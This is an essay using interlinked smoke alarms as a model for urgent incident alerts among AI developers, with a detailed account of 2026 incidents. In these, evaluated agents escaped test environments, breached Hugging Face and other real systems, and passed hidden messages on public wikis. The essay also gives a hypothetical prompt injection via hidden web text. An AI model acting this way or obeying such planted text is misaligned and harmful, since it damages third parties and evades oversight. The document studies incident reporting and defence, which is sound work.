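# Interlinked smoke alarms as a model for sharing incident alerts among AI systems and their developers

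## How interlinked smoke alarms work and why every unit sounds

Interlinked smoke alarms are joined by wire or radio so that all of them sound when one detects smoke. American sources usually call them interconnected alarms. US fire codes have required them in new houses since 1989, and Scottish law now requires them in every home.

The arrangement is also a possible model for artificial intelligence (AI). One AI model may run in thousands of places. When one copy misbehaves, or an attacker finds a way past its safeguards, the organisations running the other copies may not hear about it, and nor may companies whose own models have the same weakness. A shared route for urgent warnings would do the job of the wire between the alarms. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the household system, and the evidence for that system is messier than its simple design suggests.

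### A fire in one room and a sleeper in another

A lone smoke alarm protects only the people who can hear it, and houses muffle sound well. The US product standard, UL 217, requires an alarm to produce at least 85 dBA ten feet from the horn. The "A" means the measurement is weighted to roughly match the sensitivity of the human ear. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a drop of 10 leaves a tenth of the sound power and a drop of 20 leaves a hundredth.

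In *The Audibility of Smoke Alarms in Residential Homes*, Lee (2005), an engineer at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), measured how loud a smoke alarm is in different rooms of a house. Lee set off a battery-powered alarm in three houses built between 1960 and 1989, with the heating and air conditioning off, and moved a microphone from room to room. The smallest was a 1,120-square-foot ranch house with a basement. When the alarm was in the hallway, the sound levels in its three bedrooms were 85, 85 and 96 dBA with their doors open, and 77, 71 and 88 dBA with them shut. When the alarm was inside one bedroom and the doors were shut, the levels in the other two were 62 and 61 dBA. When the alarm was at the foot of the basement stairs, the level in the main bedroom was 52 dBA with its door open and 45 dBA with it shut.

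Lee drew a rule of thumb from all three houses: a closed lightweight door reduces the sound in the next room by 10 to 20 decibels, and each storey reduces it by about 20. An alarm measured around 50 dBA from one floor away and behind a door, and around 30 dBA from a basement to a closed bedroom two levels up. Three timber-framed houses with plasterboard walls are a small sample, but a later reading agrees with the figure for doors. In FSRI's *Close Before You Doze*, a demonstration by a US fire research institute in October 2017, the sound in a bedroom fell from 95 dBA to 78 when the door was closed.

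Lee cites data suggesting that about 70 dBA will wake most adults, though 55 to 60 dBA will wake some in a quiet room. A room air conditioner alone can produce 55 dBA. So the hallway alarm in the ranch house would probably have woken people behind closed doors, but the basement alarm probably would not have.

Those thresholds apply to adults with good hearing. Alarm horns sound at 3,000 to 4,000 hertz, and age damages hearing most at high frequencies. By 65, a person has typically lost about 30 decibels of hearing at 3,000 hertz. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), written for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which develops US fire codes, lists other groups whom an alarm is less likely to wake, including young children, people short of sleep and people who have taken alcohol or sleeping medication. It also describes tests by researchers who preferred a stricter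 threshold of 75 dBA. Only an unusually loud alarm of 105 dBA, with every door open, consistently exceeded that threshold outside the room where it sounded.

Doors and distance impede smoke as well as sound. The same researchers gave up on closed-door trials early because so little smoke escaped that alarms in the hallway and adjacent rooms detected none of it. Distance and large rooms also dilute smoke and delay detection. For someone sleeping behind a closed door, the alarm near the fire is therefore too faint, and the alarm near the bed has no smoke to detect. Lee warns that by the time enough smoke reaches that nearer alarm to set it off, the occupants may have only seconds to get out.

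It makes more sense to hang a horn near the bed and set it off from the basement than to make the basement horn louder. In the ranch house, sound lost 52 decibels between the basement and the closed bedroom, so an alarm would have had to produce about 122 dBA at the foot of the stairs to deliver 70 in the bedroom. Lee puts the threshold of pain at about 135.

### What happens when one unit detects smoke

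Each unit in an interlinked set is a complete smoke alarm, with its own sensor and horn, and is connected to the others. The connection can be wired or wireless, according to the CPSC's consumer advice.

When smoke reaches one alarm and its sensor reading crosses a preset level, that alarm, called the *initiating unit*, sounds its horn and signals the others at the same time. In a wired set, it typically does this by putting a small voltage on a conductor that connects all the units. In a wireless set, it transmits a coded radio message, which the other units recognise because the installer paired them beforehand. Every unit that receives the signal then sounds too.

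The receiving units have detected no smoke, and the air around them may be clean. They cannot check whether the initiating unit's alarm was correct. They sound anyway by design, because a unit that waited to detect smoke itself would be no better than an unlinked one.

Safer Scotland (2022) describes two types of interlinked alarm for householders in Scotland, sealed battery units that people can fit themselves and mains units that need an electrician to install. Both types link by radio, so they do not depend on the household's WiFi or internet connection.

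The signal indicates only that there is smoke somewhere in the house. US alarms all use the same pattern of three pulses and a pause, so people cannot tell by ear which room is on fire. Manufacturers usually identify the initiating unit with a light. On many models, its red light flashes rapidly while the lights on the others stay dark or keep their normal slow blink. Some sets also have a button that silences every unit except the initiating one. These conventions vary by manufacturer, which makes them hard to remember when an alarm sounds at night.

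Pressing the hush button on the initiating unit typically makes its sensor less sensitive for several minutes, so it stops signalling and the other units fall silent too. Pressing the button on another unit may quiet that unit or do nothing, depending on the model, because the signal is still arriving. On many models, thick smoke overrides the hush. Ahrens recommends a hush feature or a photoelectric sensor for alarms that have to hang near a stove, because people disable alarms that go off during cooking. Hushing stops the noise without disabling the alarm.

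If the wire breaks or the radio fails, each unit works as a single alarm. It still detects smoke in its own room and sounds its own horn, because the parts that do this are inside the unit and don't depend on the link, but it can no longer set off the other alarms. Some link faults can cause further problems, such as setting off every horn for no reason. A mains alarm without a battery stops working in a power cut, whether or not the link works.

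### What the rules require

Lee traces how the US rules expanded in stages. In 1989 the NFPA's standard for household alarms, then numbered NFPA 74, called for interlinked alarms on every level of a new home and outside the sleeping areas. In 1993, renumbered NFPA 72, it added alarms inside the bedrooms because closed doors muffle the sound. In 1996 it added battery backup for hardwired alarms. The NFPA did not extend the 1989 and 1993 requirements to existing homes, largely because of the cost to their owners, and most US homes were built before the rules.

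Fire tests supported the move to put alarms in bedrooms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology burned furnishings in full-scale tests and found that adding bedroom alarms to those on every level gave occupants from 3 seconds to more than 15 minutes of extra escape time, depending on the fire. Part of that gain doesn't depend on interlinking, because an alarm in the bedroom where a fire starts detects it sooner.

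*Smoke Alarm and Carbon Monoxide Detector Location Requirements* (EC&M, 2023), by Joseph Alexander, the chief building official of a city in Georgia, summarises the later version of NFPA 72 and the residential building code that refers to it. A home needs an alarm in each bedroom, another within 21 feet of each bedroom door, and at least one on every level, including basements. Where the code requires more than one alarm, the builder must interconnect them, and may use approved wireless units to do so. The alarms run on the building's wiring, with a battery as backup. The rules apply to older houses when their owners do work that needs a permit. NFPA 72 is a model code, so it has legal force only where a state or city adopts it.

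Scotland, by contrast, started with existing homes. The Scottish Government's *Fire and smoke alarms* calls for a smoke alarm in the most-used living room, one in every hallway and landing, and a heat alarm in the kitchen, all on the ceiling and all interlinked. A heat alarm responds to temperature, so ordinary cooking is less likely to set it off. The property's owner is responsible for the alarms. A 2019 order added them to the "tolerable standard", the minimum condition for Scottish housing, as the Scottish Government's *Satisfactory fire and carbon monoxide detection* explains. The order requires only "satisfactory equipment" to detect fire and give warning of it; the government's guidance specifies the rooms and the interlinking. The Scottish Government (2021) delayed the start date by a year, to 1 February 2022, because the pandemic had made it hard for owners to get the work done.

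The Scottish list leaves out bedrooms, so the sound of an alarm on the landing still has to get through the bedroom door. In Lee's ranch house, a hallway alarm reached the sleeper through the door at 71 to 88 dBA, but it could not have got through a floor as well. With interlinked alarms it doesn't have to, because the alarm on the landing sounds even when the fire is on another floor.

### How much difference the link makes in real fires

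There is less evidence from actual fires than from acoustics. Ahrens points out that the national database of US fire department reports does not record whether alarms were interlinked. The database also omits the great majority of home fires, because people deal with them themselves. The best available figures come from a telephone survey that the CPSC ran to find those unreported fires.

Greene's *Comparison of the characteristics of fire and non-fire households* describes a telephone survey of the United States. Between June 2004 and September 2005, interviewers dialled about 580,000 random landline numbers and asked whether the household had had a fire in the previous 90 days. A fire meant any incident with unwanted flames or smoke that could have caused damage if left alone. They found 916 households with 961 fires, 64% of which were cooking fires.

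NFPA publications have since made a good deal of the results on alarms. The NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires Fact Sheet* reports that interlinked alarms sounded in 53% of fires and alerted people in 26%. In homes with alarms on every floor, interlinked or not, the figures were 37% and 15%. In homes without alarms on every floor they were 4% and 2%. Ahrens gives a fuller set, including the homes whose alarms were not interlinked:

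| Alarms in the home | Sounded | Alerted someone | Gave the only alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlinked | 53% | 26% | 26% |
| Not interlinked | 27% | 10% | 8% |
| On every floor | 37% | 15% | 12% |
| Not on every floor | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| In every bedroom | 36% | 16% | 13% |
| Not in every bedroom | 28% | 10% | 9% |

The groups behind the fact sheet's three pairs of numbers overlap, so the pairs don't form a simple ranking with interlinked alarms at the top. Many homes with interlinked alarms must also have alarms on every floor, so the 53% and the 37% partly describe the same houses. The first two rows of the table make a better comparison, and the gap there is wider, at 26% against 10% for alerting someone.

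Even so, the two rows cover different kinds of homes. The codes applied to new construction, so interlinked alarms will be more common in newer homes, which also tend to have more alarms and mains power. Mains power matters by itself, since Ahrens found that hardwired alarms operated in 94% of reported fires large enough to set them off, compared with 81% for battery-powered alarms.

In the first column, interlinked alarms sounded in about twice as many fires as unlinked ones, even though a link cannot help a sensor detect smoke. When alarms stayed silent in this survey, it was generally because the smoke never reached them, so much of the difference may come from having more alarms in better places. Some unlinked alarms may also have sounded in an empty part of the house without anyone knowing to report it, in which case the link explains some of the difference.

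When interlinked alarms sounded, they alerted someone about half the time (26 out of 53), compared with a little over a third of the time (10 out of 27) for unlinked alarms. The overall advantage of 2.6 to 1 therefore combines a factor of about 2 for sounding at all with a factor of about 1.3 for alerting someone once they sounded. A link should most directly affect the second factor, which is the smaller one. The survey data can't show how much each possible cause contributed to the first.

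The low percentages for alerting anyone understate how well the alarms worked. Most of these fires were small, and a cook watching a pan burn already knows about the fire, so an alarm can work properly without alerting anyone. The survey is also least reliable on the most serious fires because, as Greene notes, people in hospital or driven from their homes could not answer the phone. In addition, the response rate was 22.5% on the strictest definition, and respondents forgot fires as the weeks passed. For these reasons, the difference between 26% and 10% is not a reliable measure of the effect of interlinking, though the sound measurements make it very likely that interlinking helps.

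### Local detection, automatic spread, human response

The household system works in three stages. First, a sensor near the smoke detects it. The link then carries the warning to every other unit without anyone deciding to send it. Finally, people wake up, work out what is happening and leave.

Each stage can fail separately, and a link improves only the middle one. Figures that Ahrens cites give some idea of the third. Between 2013 and 2018, alarms operated but did not raise the alarm in 11 to 12% of reported dwelling fires in England. In about three-fifths of these cases, a person had already noticed the fire. In about a fifth, nobody was within hearing distance, and a link might have helped if somebody was at home. In 13%, the occupants did not respond, and it is unclear whether more horns would have changed that.

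The middle stage is unusual because it requires no judgement from anybody. This works in a home for reasons that have little to do with electronics. Fire in any room threatens everyone in the house. The people woken by a false alarm are the same people a real one saves, and a single owner can install every unit and set the terms for all of them. The right response is to get out, almost regardless of where the fire is, so a signal that means only "smoke, somewhere" is enough to act on.

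### What counts as a room when the alarm is about AI

Applying this pattern to AI requires a few definitions. A *developer* is a company that trains an AI model. A *deployer* is an organisation that runs a model, its own or another's, in a product or service. Many developers are also deployers. An *AI agent* is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps by itself, for instance by browsing websites, running code or sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. A *fleet* is all the running copies of one model or of closely related models, wherever they run.

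An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, took unauthorised action or had its safeguards defeated. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm or was stopped in time. Households have near misses too. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens reports, 22% of people whose smoke alarm had gone off in the past year said its most recent alert had warned them of something that could have become a fire.

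In a hypothetical case, a travel company (the deployer) runs a booking agent on a model that another company (the developer) trained. A hotel's web page contains hidden text telling any agent that reads it to send the customer's card details to a stranger, and the agent does so. This is an incident, but it would have been a near miss if a filter had blocked the outgoing message. A bank and a law firm run agents on the same model. Their agents belong to the same fleet as the booking agent, and the same hidden text might well work on them.

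An *alert* is a short, urgent message warning others that an incident may affect them too, and a *shared alert channel* is an agreed way for one developer or deployer to send alerts to the others. In the invented case, the bank and the law firm would learn about the hidden text from an alert before their agents came across it. Who else should receive the alert depends on what the rooms stand for, which has two reasonable answers.

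In the first case, the rooms are the deployments of one model and the house is the fleet. The travel company, the bank and the law firm each see only their own records, like people sleeping with their doors closed. A fire starts in one room and has to spread, but copies of a model have the same flaw from the day they start running, so the first incident reveals a weakness that is already in every room. Unlike a smoke alarm, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can also change or withdraw every copy at once. If it has published the model for others to download, it cannot reach those copies and may not know who has them, so it may only be able to warn people.

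On the second answer, the rooms are separate companies, each with its own models. A flaw in one company's model may be absent from another's, so an alert is more of a guess about whether the recipient is in danger. It can still be a good guess, because developers train their models in broadly similar ways, a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may get past another's, and an attacker shut out by one company can try another. But these companies are competitors with no common owner, and nobody can link them without their consent. They are more like neighbouring houses than rooms, and the building rules in the United States and Scotland require alarms to be linked only within a home.

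## How warnings travelled in the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, four competing AI developers shared a fault, as neighbouring houses can when the same electrician wired them. OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Muse Spark) all used the same outside tester, Irregular, to measure how well their models could hack. Irregular's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and models from all four developers used it to break into the systems of real organisations. The earliest of these break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. The developers learned of the break-ins between 24 and 31 July, after OpenAI published a warning about a different incident.

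### What one company's incident can tell another

Sharing alerts only makes sense if companies have flaws in common. Copies of a single model have the most in common, as two incidents involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 show. During one of Irregular's tests, the model published a malicious software package on a real public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In late July, during tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the same model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it.

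The two testers saw this kind of behaviour at very different rates. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, across several models. For Mythos 5 alone, the figure in AISI's *Incident Report* works out at 9 runs out of 43. AISI had given its agents open internet access and a very hard task, so the rates aren't comparable as measures of the model. But they show that a flaw that looks negligible in one setting can be common in another, and that the company that sees it first may not be the one most exposed to it.

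Companies also share test environments. In the scenario that caused most of the trouble at Irregular, the tester had invented a company name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from several developers then attacked the real company in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations. The developers had separate models and security teams, but all relied on one contractor's settings. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once.

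A route already exists for warnings about flaws in shared software. The finder tells the vendor, and the vendor sends every customer a fix. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that companies use to store and distribute software packages. Any other customer could have had the same flaw. OpenAI reported it to the maker, JFrog. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents on his blog, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for a single Artifactory release.

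The argument from similar training methods is weaker but has some support. OpenAI describes the research model behind its worst incident as trained to be highly persistent, and AISI names persistence as one reason for what Mythos 5 did. Irregular remarks that most leading models found its accidental target easy to break into. However, the models did not all behave alike once they were inside. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's model stopped when it realised the same thing. An alert about one developer's model is therefore only a reason for another developer to check its own.

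Problems can also pass directly between different companies' agents. In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that during the AISI tests one of its models found and used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI adds that one agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts the first agent had left behind. This is more like a fire spreading between rooms than a defect present in every room from the start.

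Other failures are local. A stolen password concerns only its owner and the people whose data it protects, and a wrong setting on one company's network concerns only that company. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had access to the OpenAI research model, so nobody else had a copy to worry about. But even a local failure can give others something to check. After OpenAI's incident, it was whether agents in a supposedly sealed test could reach the internet.

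### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

Hugging Face is a platform where people publish and download AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, and the agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

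The early dates in the table come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report. The later dates come from statements by the developers and testers, from Sabin and, for Meta, from Willison.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruder |
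| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure and says it does not know which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacts Hugging Face; the two connect their investigations |
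| 21 July | OpenAI discloses publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 28 July | AISI detects and stops the agents in its own tests |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
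| 3 August | AISI notifies OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident in Irregular's tests |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents in Irregular's tests |

The first alert came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI saw it within a day and asked whether it had been harmed too, not realising that it was responsible. The mistake was understandable, because Hugging Face had described an unknown attacker and could not say whether the model was a hosted one that someone had tricked or one that anybody could download. Two days later OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, but the company still saw no connection. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI recognised its part only after it contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials.

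On 20 July Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its investigation. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face already had that name on 16 July. If it did, a private message then listing the machines involved might have let OpenAI recognise its own involvement almost at once. The days in between mattered because OpenAI did not stop the test until after the alert of 19 July, and on that day agents gained administrator-level control over part of its research network.

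A faster alert would not have protected Hugging Face. The agents went from running code in one part of its systems to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and people may need most of that time to read a warning, believe it and find the right colleague. The warning could do more for organisations that the agents had not yet reached or that unknowingly had the same problem.

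There were also earlier signs inside OpenAI. Axios reports that the company saw some of them weeks before the breach, and *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that worked together for months beforehand. Those signs were near misses in the sense used here. A channel between companies would not have helped, because the people who could have acted on the signs worked at OpenAI, which had already seen them.

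### Did the warning lead to useful searches?

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened. Anthropic began its review two days later and says it did so in response. It went through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day it had stopped all its hacking tests and identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

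Those incidents would probably not have come to light without OpenAI's warning, which gave Anthropic something specific to look for in records it already held. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 1 in 235 chance of opening one of them. Hacking tests are also full of suspicious activity by design, and Irregular notes that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in them. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

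The search then prompted others. Anthropic notified Irregular on Monday 27 July. Irregular checked its logs and, on Wednesday 29 July, told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. This incident was separate from the one OpenAI had warned everyone else about eight days earlier. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all the relevant developers had heard by late July. Meta and Google therefore seem to have learned of their incidents from Irregular, which knew what fault to look for and which customers had used the faulty environment.

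By contrast, OpenAI's public warning does not appear to have helped AISI. AISI began its own tests on 25 July, four days after the warning, and deliberately gave the agents open internet access. It has since said that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving by an unusual route, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI responded well, but it does not credit the warning in its account, and it audited its past tests only after its own incident.

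The difference may be due to how each recipient interpreted the warning. OpenAI had described models that broke out of a sealed environment. Anthropic ran tests in environments it believed were sealed, so the warning applied to it directly. AISI's agents were not in a sealed environment, and a reader there could reasonably have concluded that the warning did not apply to AISI. That is a guess about AISI's reasoning, but it is consistent with the dates.

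A second productive search followed a warning from independent researchers, who showed in September that OpenAI agents had been using public wikis as message boards. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and was a possible victim, then searched its own sites and confirmed that OpenAI agents had been active there as well. According to Willison, the edits there appear to have begun on 12 May, one day after the first known test edits on the other wiki.

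Two good examples don't show how often warnings work, because a company that searched its records and found nothing has little reason to announce it, and one that ignored the warning has even less. Anthropic's search was also unusually manageable because it had kept the transcripts and could search them for something specific. The July record is strong evidence that a warning can uncover incidents that nobody would have found otherwise, but it gives little idea of how many recipients would look.

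### Three delays

The time taken to report an incident can mean any of three intervals, each with different causes of delay and different remedies. The first is the time from the start of the incident until whoever ran the agents noticed it. The second is the time from noticing to telling the victim. The third is the time from noticing to telling other developers, privately or by publishing.

| Incident | To detect | To tell the victim | To tell other developers |
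|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | About 11 days | Same day, though the victim already knew | 1 day |
| Claude in Irregular's tests | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days, with one victim still not reached by 30 July | 6 days |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | 2 to 3 months | Google gave no date | About 7 weeks |
| Claude and GPT in AISI's tests | Up to 3 days | Within about a week for GitHub, the platform affected | 6 days for OpenAI |

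The delay shown in the table for Hugging Face runs to 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. The delay to the first internal alert was ten days.

In three of the four rows, detection took longer than telling other developers. The exception is AISI, which caught its agents within three days. Google took by far the longest to tell other developers. Willison notes that it knew about its incidents in July and confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Its explanation was that the model had done no harm to the companies and had stopped each time it identified them as real. Whatever the law required, Google's own threshold for going public was harm, which a near miss did not meet. Meta was quicker, but it too confirmed its incident the day a news site reported it, according to CTV News.

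In the German wiki case, the third delay was long and the first is uncertain. OpenAI agents took over a disused wiki and exchanged thousands of messages there over several weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Within days, outside researchers had identified at least 12 more affected websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Some of the same researchers, rather than OpenAI, then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, about four months earlier, in May.

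Public bodies also waited a long time. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates don't show how much of the roughly three-month delay passed before OpenAI noticed the breach and how much passed before it told the government. The difference matters a good deal when judging OpenAI, because failing to notice is a monitoring problem, while failing to tell is a decision. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in a *New York Times* report quoted by Willison that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff step in at once and stop training if a model goes online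 in ways it shouldn't.

In a smaller case of the same kind, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) covered the aftermath. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted very little police time. But detecting and reporting it took about two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, together with others. Its agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, according to another *New York Times* report that Willison quotes.

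The number of organisations to notify grew as the searches went on. On 28 July OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other tests. In October Reuters reported that OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the size of the increase suggests that much of the delay came from working out which organisations the agents had interacted with.

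Outsiders can tell the delays apart only when somebody publishes dates. OpenAI and Hugging Face both did, which is why their incident is the best documented of the year. Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI published paired reports on agents that had probed Epoch's website, which let readers compare two accounts of the same event. Irregular did not give the number or dates of its incidents in its post, and was criticized for this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular also said it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google had not yet commented when the post came out in August.

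### Where a shared channel could have saved time

An alert channel can speed up every detection after the first, but not the first itself, because there is nothing to send until somebody notices an incident. Anthropic's earliest incident in Irregular's environment happened in April, and Google's three happened there in May. If someone had caught the April incident at the time and warned Irregular's other customers, Google might have avoided all three. But nobody detected it then, so a better channel would not have helped.

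The clearest missed opportunity for a warning came on Friday 24 July. By then Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, and AISI started testing the same model the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on Monday, but neither Anthropic nor AISI reports any warning to AISI before AISI's own monitoring raised an alarm on Tuesday. An alert naming the model on Friday evening would have reached AISI before it ran the model 43 times with open internet access. AISI might still have gone ahead, as it did after OpenAI's warning, but this alert would have been much harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem because it would have named a model AISI was about to test.

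Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, and OpenAI heard from Irregular on the 29th. During those five days, any developer still using the faulty environment risked another break-in. A direct warning from Anthropic would have been faster and could have gained Irregular's other customers a few days, but Anthropic may not have known which of its competitors used that environment. Irregular did know, which made it a natural *hub* (a central body through which all the alerts pass) for this fault, and it passed on the warning fairly quickly without any formal arrangement. It has since called for clearer ways to share information between organisations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how the incidents affected such companies.

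Google's seven weeks of silence were less serious for its competitors than they appear in the table. By the end of July, the other developers had already learned about the fault from Irregular, and Anthropic's account of it was public. They missed evidence about how another company's model behaves once it discovers that its target is real. That evidence is useful to researchers but not urgent.

A channel limited to developers and deployers would have least helped the organisations that waited longest. Medicare and the Philadelphia police do not train AI models, so a message to OpenAI's competitors would not have reached them. They needed a direct call from the company whose agent had been on their site. The operators of the wikis and of RubyGems needed one too, but their own servers also held traces of the agents from May onwards, four months before outside researchers connected the evidence.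 Any of these operators could have been the first to report the incidents if they had recognised the traces and known whom to tell.

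## Alert channels that exist or are planned

The four developers whose models broke into real companies during Irregular's tests had already agreed to share warnings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began in July 2023, and signed its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Since then, governments and companies have set up or proposed at least six other schemes that might carry news of AI incidents, but hardly any of them is designed to get an urgent warning from one developer to another.

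### Between sharing and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May, distinguishes three activities that it says people often confuse. *Information sharing* is the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, mostly before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. *Incident response* is containing an incident and recovering from it, led by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams.

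An interlinked smoke alarm doesn't fit any of these headings. The table condenses the Forum's comparison and adds the alarm in the last column.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Interlinked alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies an incident | At once |
| Direction | Many to many | Company to authority | Varies | One to all |
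| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair | Getting everyone at risk to act |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties | Everyone in the house |

The alarm is as fast as incident response and reaches as many parties as information sharing. A developer that only responds to an incident repairs its own system, while other systems with the same flaw keep running. If it also files a report, an authority learns of the incident but may not pass the report on. Information sharing eventually reaches the right companies, but it has no deadline. The Forum lists outsiders who may help with a response, such as forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but it does not list competitors who may have the same problem.

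Some of the Forum's advice applies to alerts too. The Forum warns that under a vague mandate, participants can get too much information without context or priority, and the information can also fail to reach the people who most need it because nobody has designated them to receive it. Something like the second problem may have happened in July, when OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and got in touch as a worried customer.

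The Forum would rather have companies share near misses voluntarily than be required to report them, and it wants reporting deadlines that leave time for proper analysis. Its members are the companies that reporting laws would bind, so its preference for narrow duties is unsurprising. Its concern about deadlines is reasonable, though. A first notice that has to explain the cause of an incident will be either late or unreliable, so a fast alert must be allowed to omit the cause.

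### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The agreement covers six companies: the four above plus Amazon and Microsoft. Any of them may send information and any may receive it. Sharing is voluntary and only members take part, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The information has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws** in frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Examples are jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from).
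- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of possible attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. The Forum mentions help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, each of which has to serve safety or security: threat detection, safer model development, incident planning, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and looking for vulnerabilities in the recipient's own systems. A company can therefore describe a weakness without permitting competitors to exploit the information commercially.

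These terms would have allowed most of the useful messages of July 2026. A model that attacks real companies without instructions to do so has a capability of concern, and searching old test records for the same behaviour, as Anthropic did, is a kind of monitoring. The terms cover Irregular's faulty test environment less clearly, because an invented company name that matches a real web domain is not a flaw in a model. Irregular also wasn't a member, so although it knew which developers had used the environment, it had to contact them outside the agreement. AISI, which was about to run its own tests, was not a recipient under the agreement.

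The published descriptions mention no deadline and no event that obliges a member to send anything. The Forum has tried something close to an alert on a small scale. It helped notify researchers doing the same work at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found.

The Frontier Model Forum's own assessment of the agreement is favourable. Its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols among the things members have shared, and says these have helped members make their models and systems safer. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

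Neither document gives the number of messages, how long they took, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but a count or a typical delay would be of little use to attackers. The most tangible product it describes is a set of resources on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose), including datasets for testing how models handle them in biology and cybersecurity. If the description is accurate, members are pooling knowledge in a worthwhile way, but this kind of sharing is slower than an alert.

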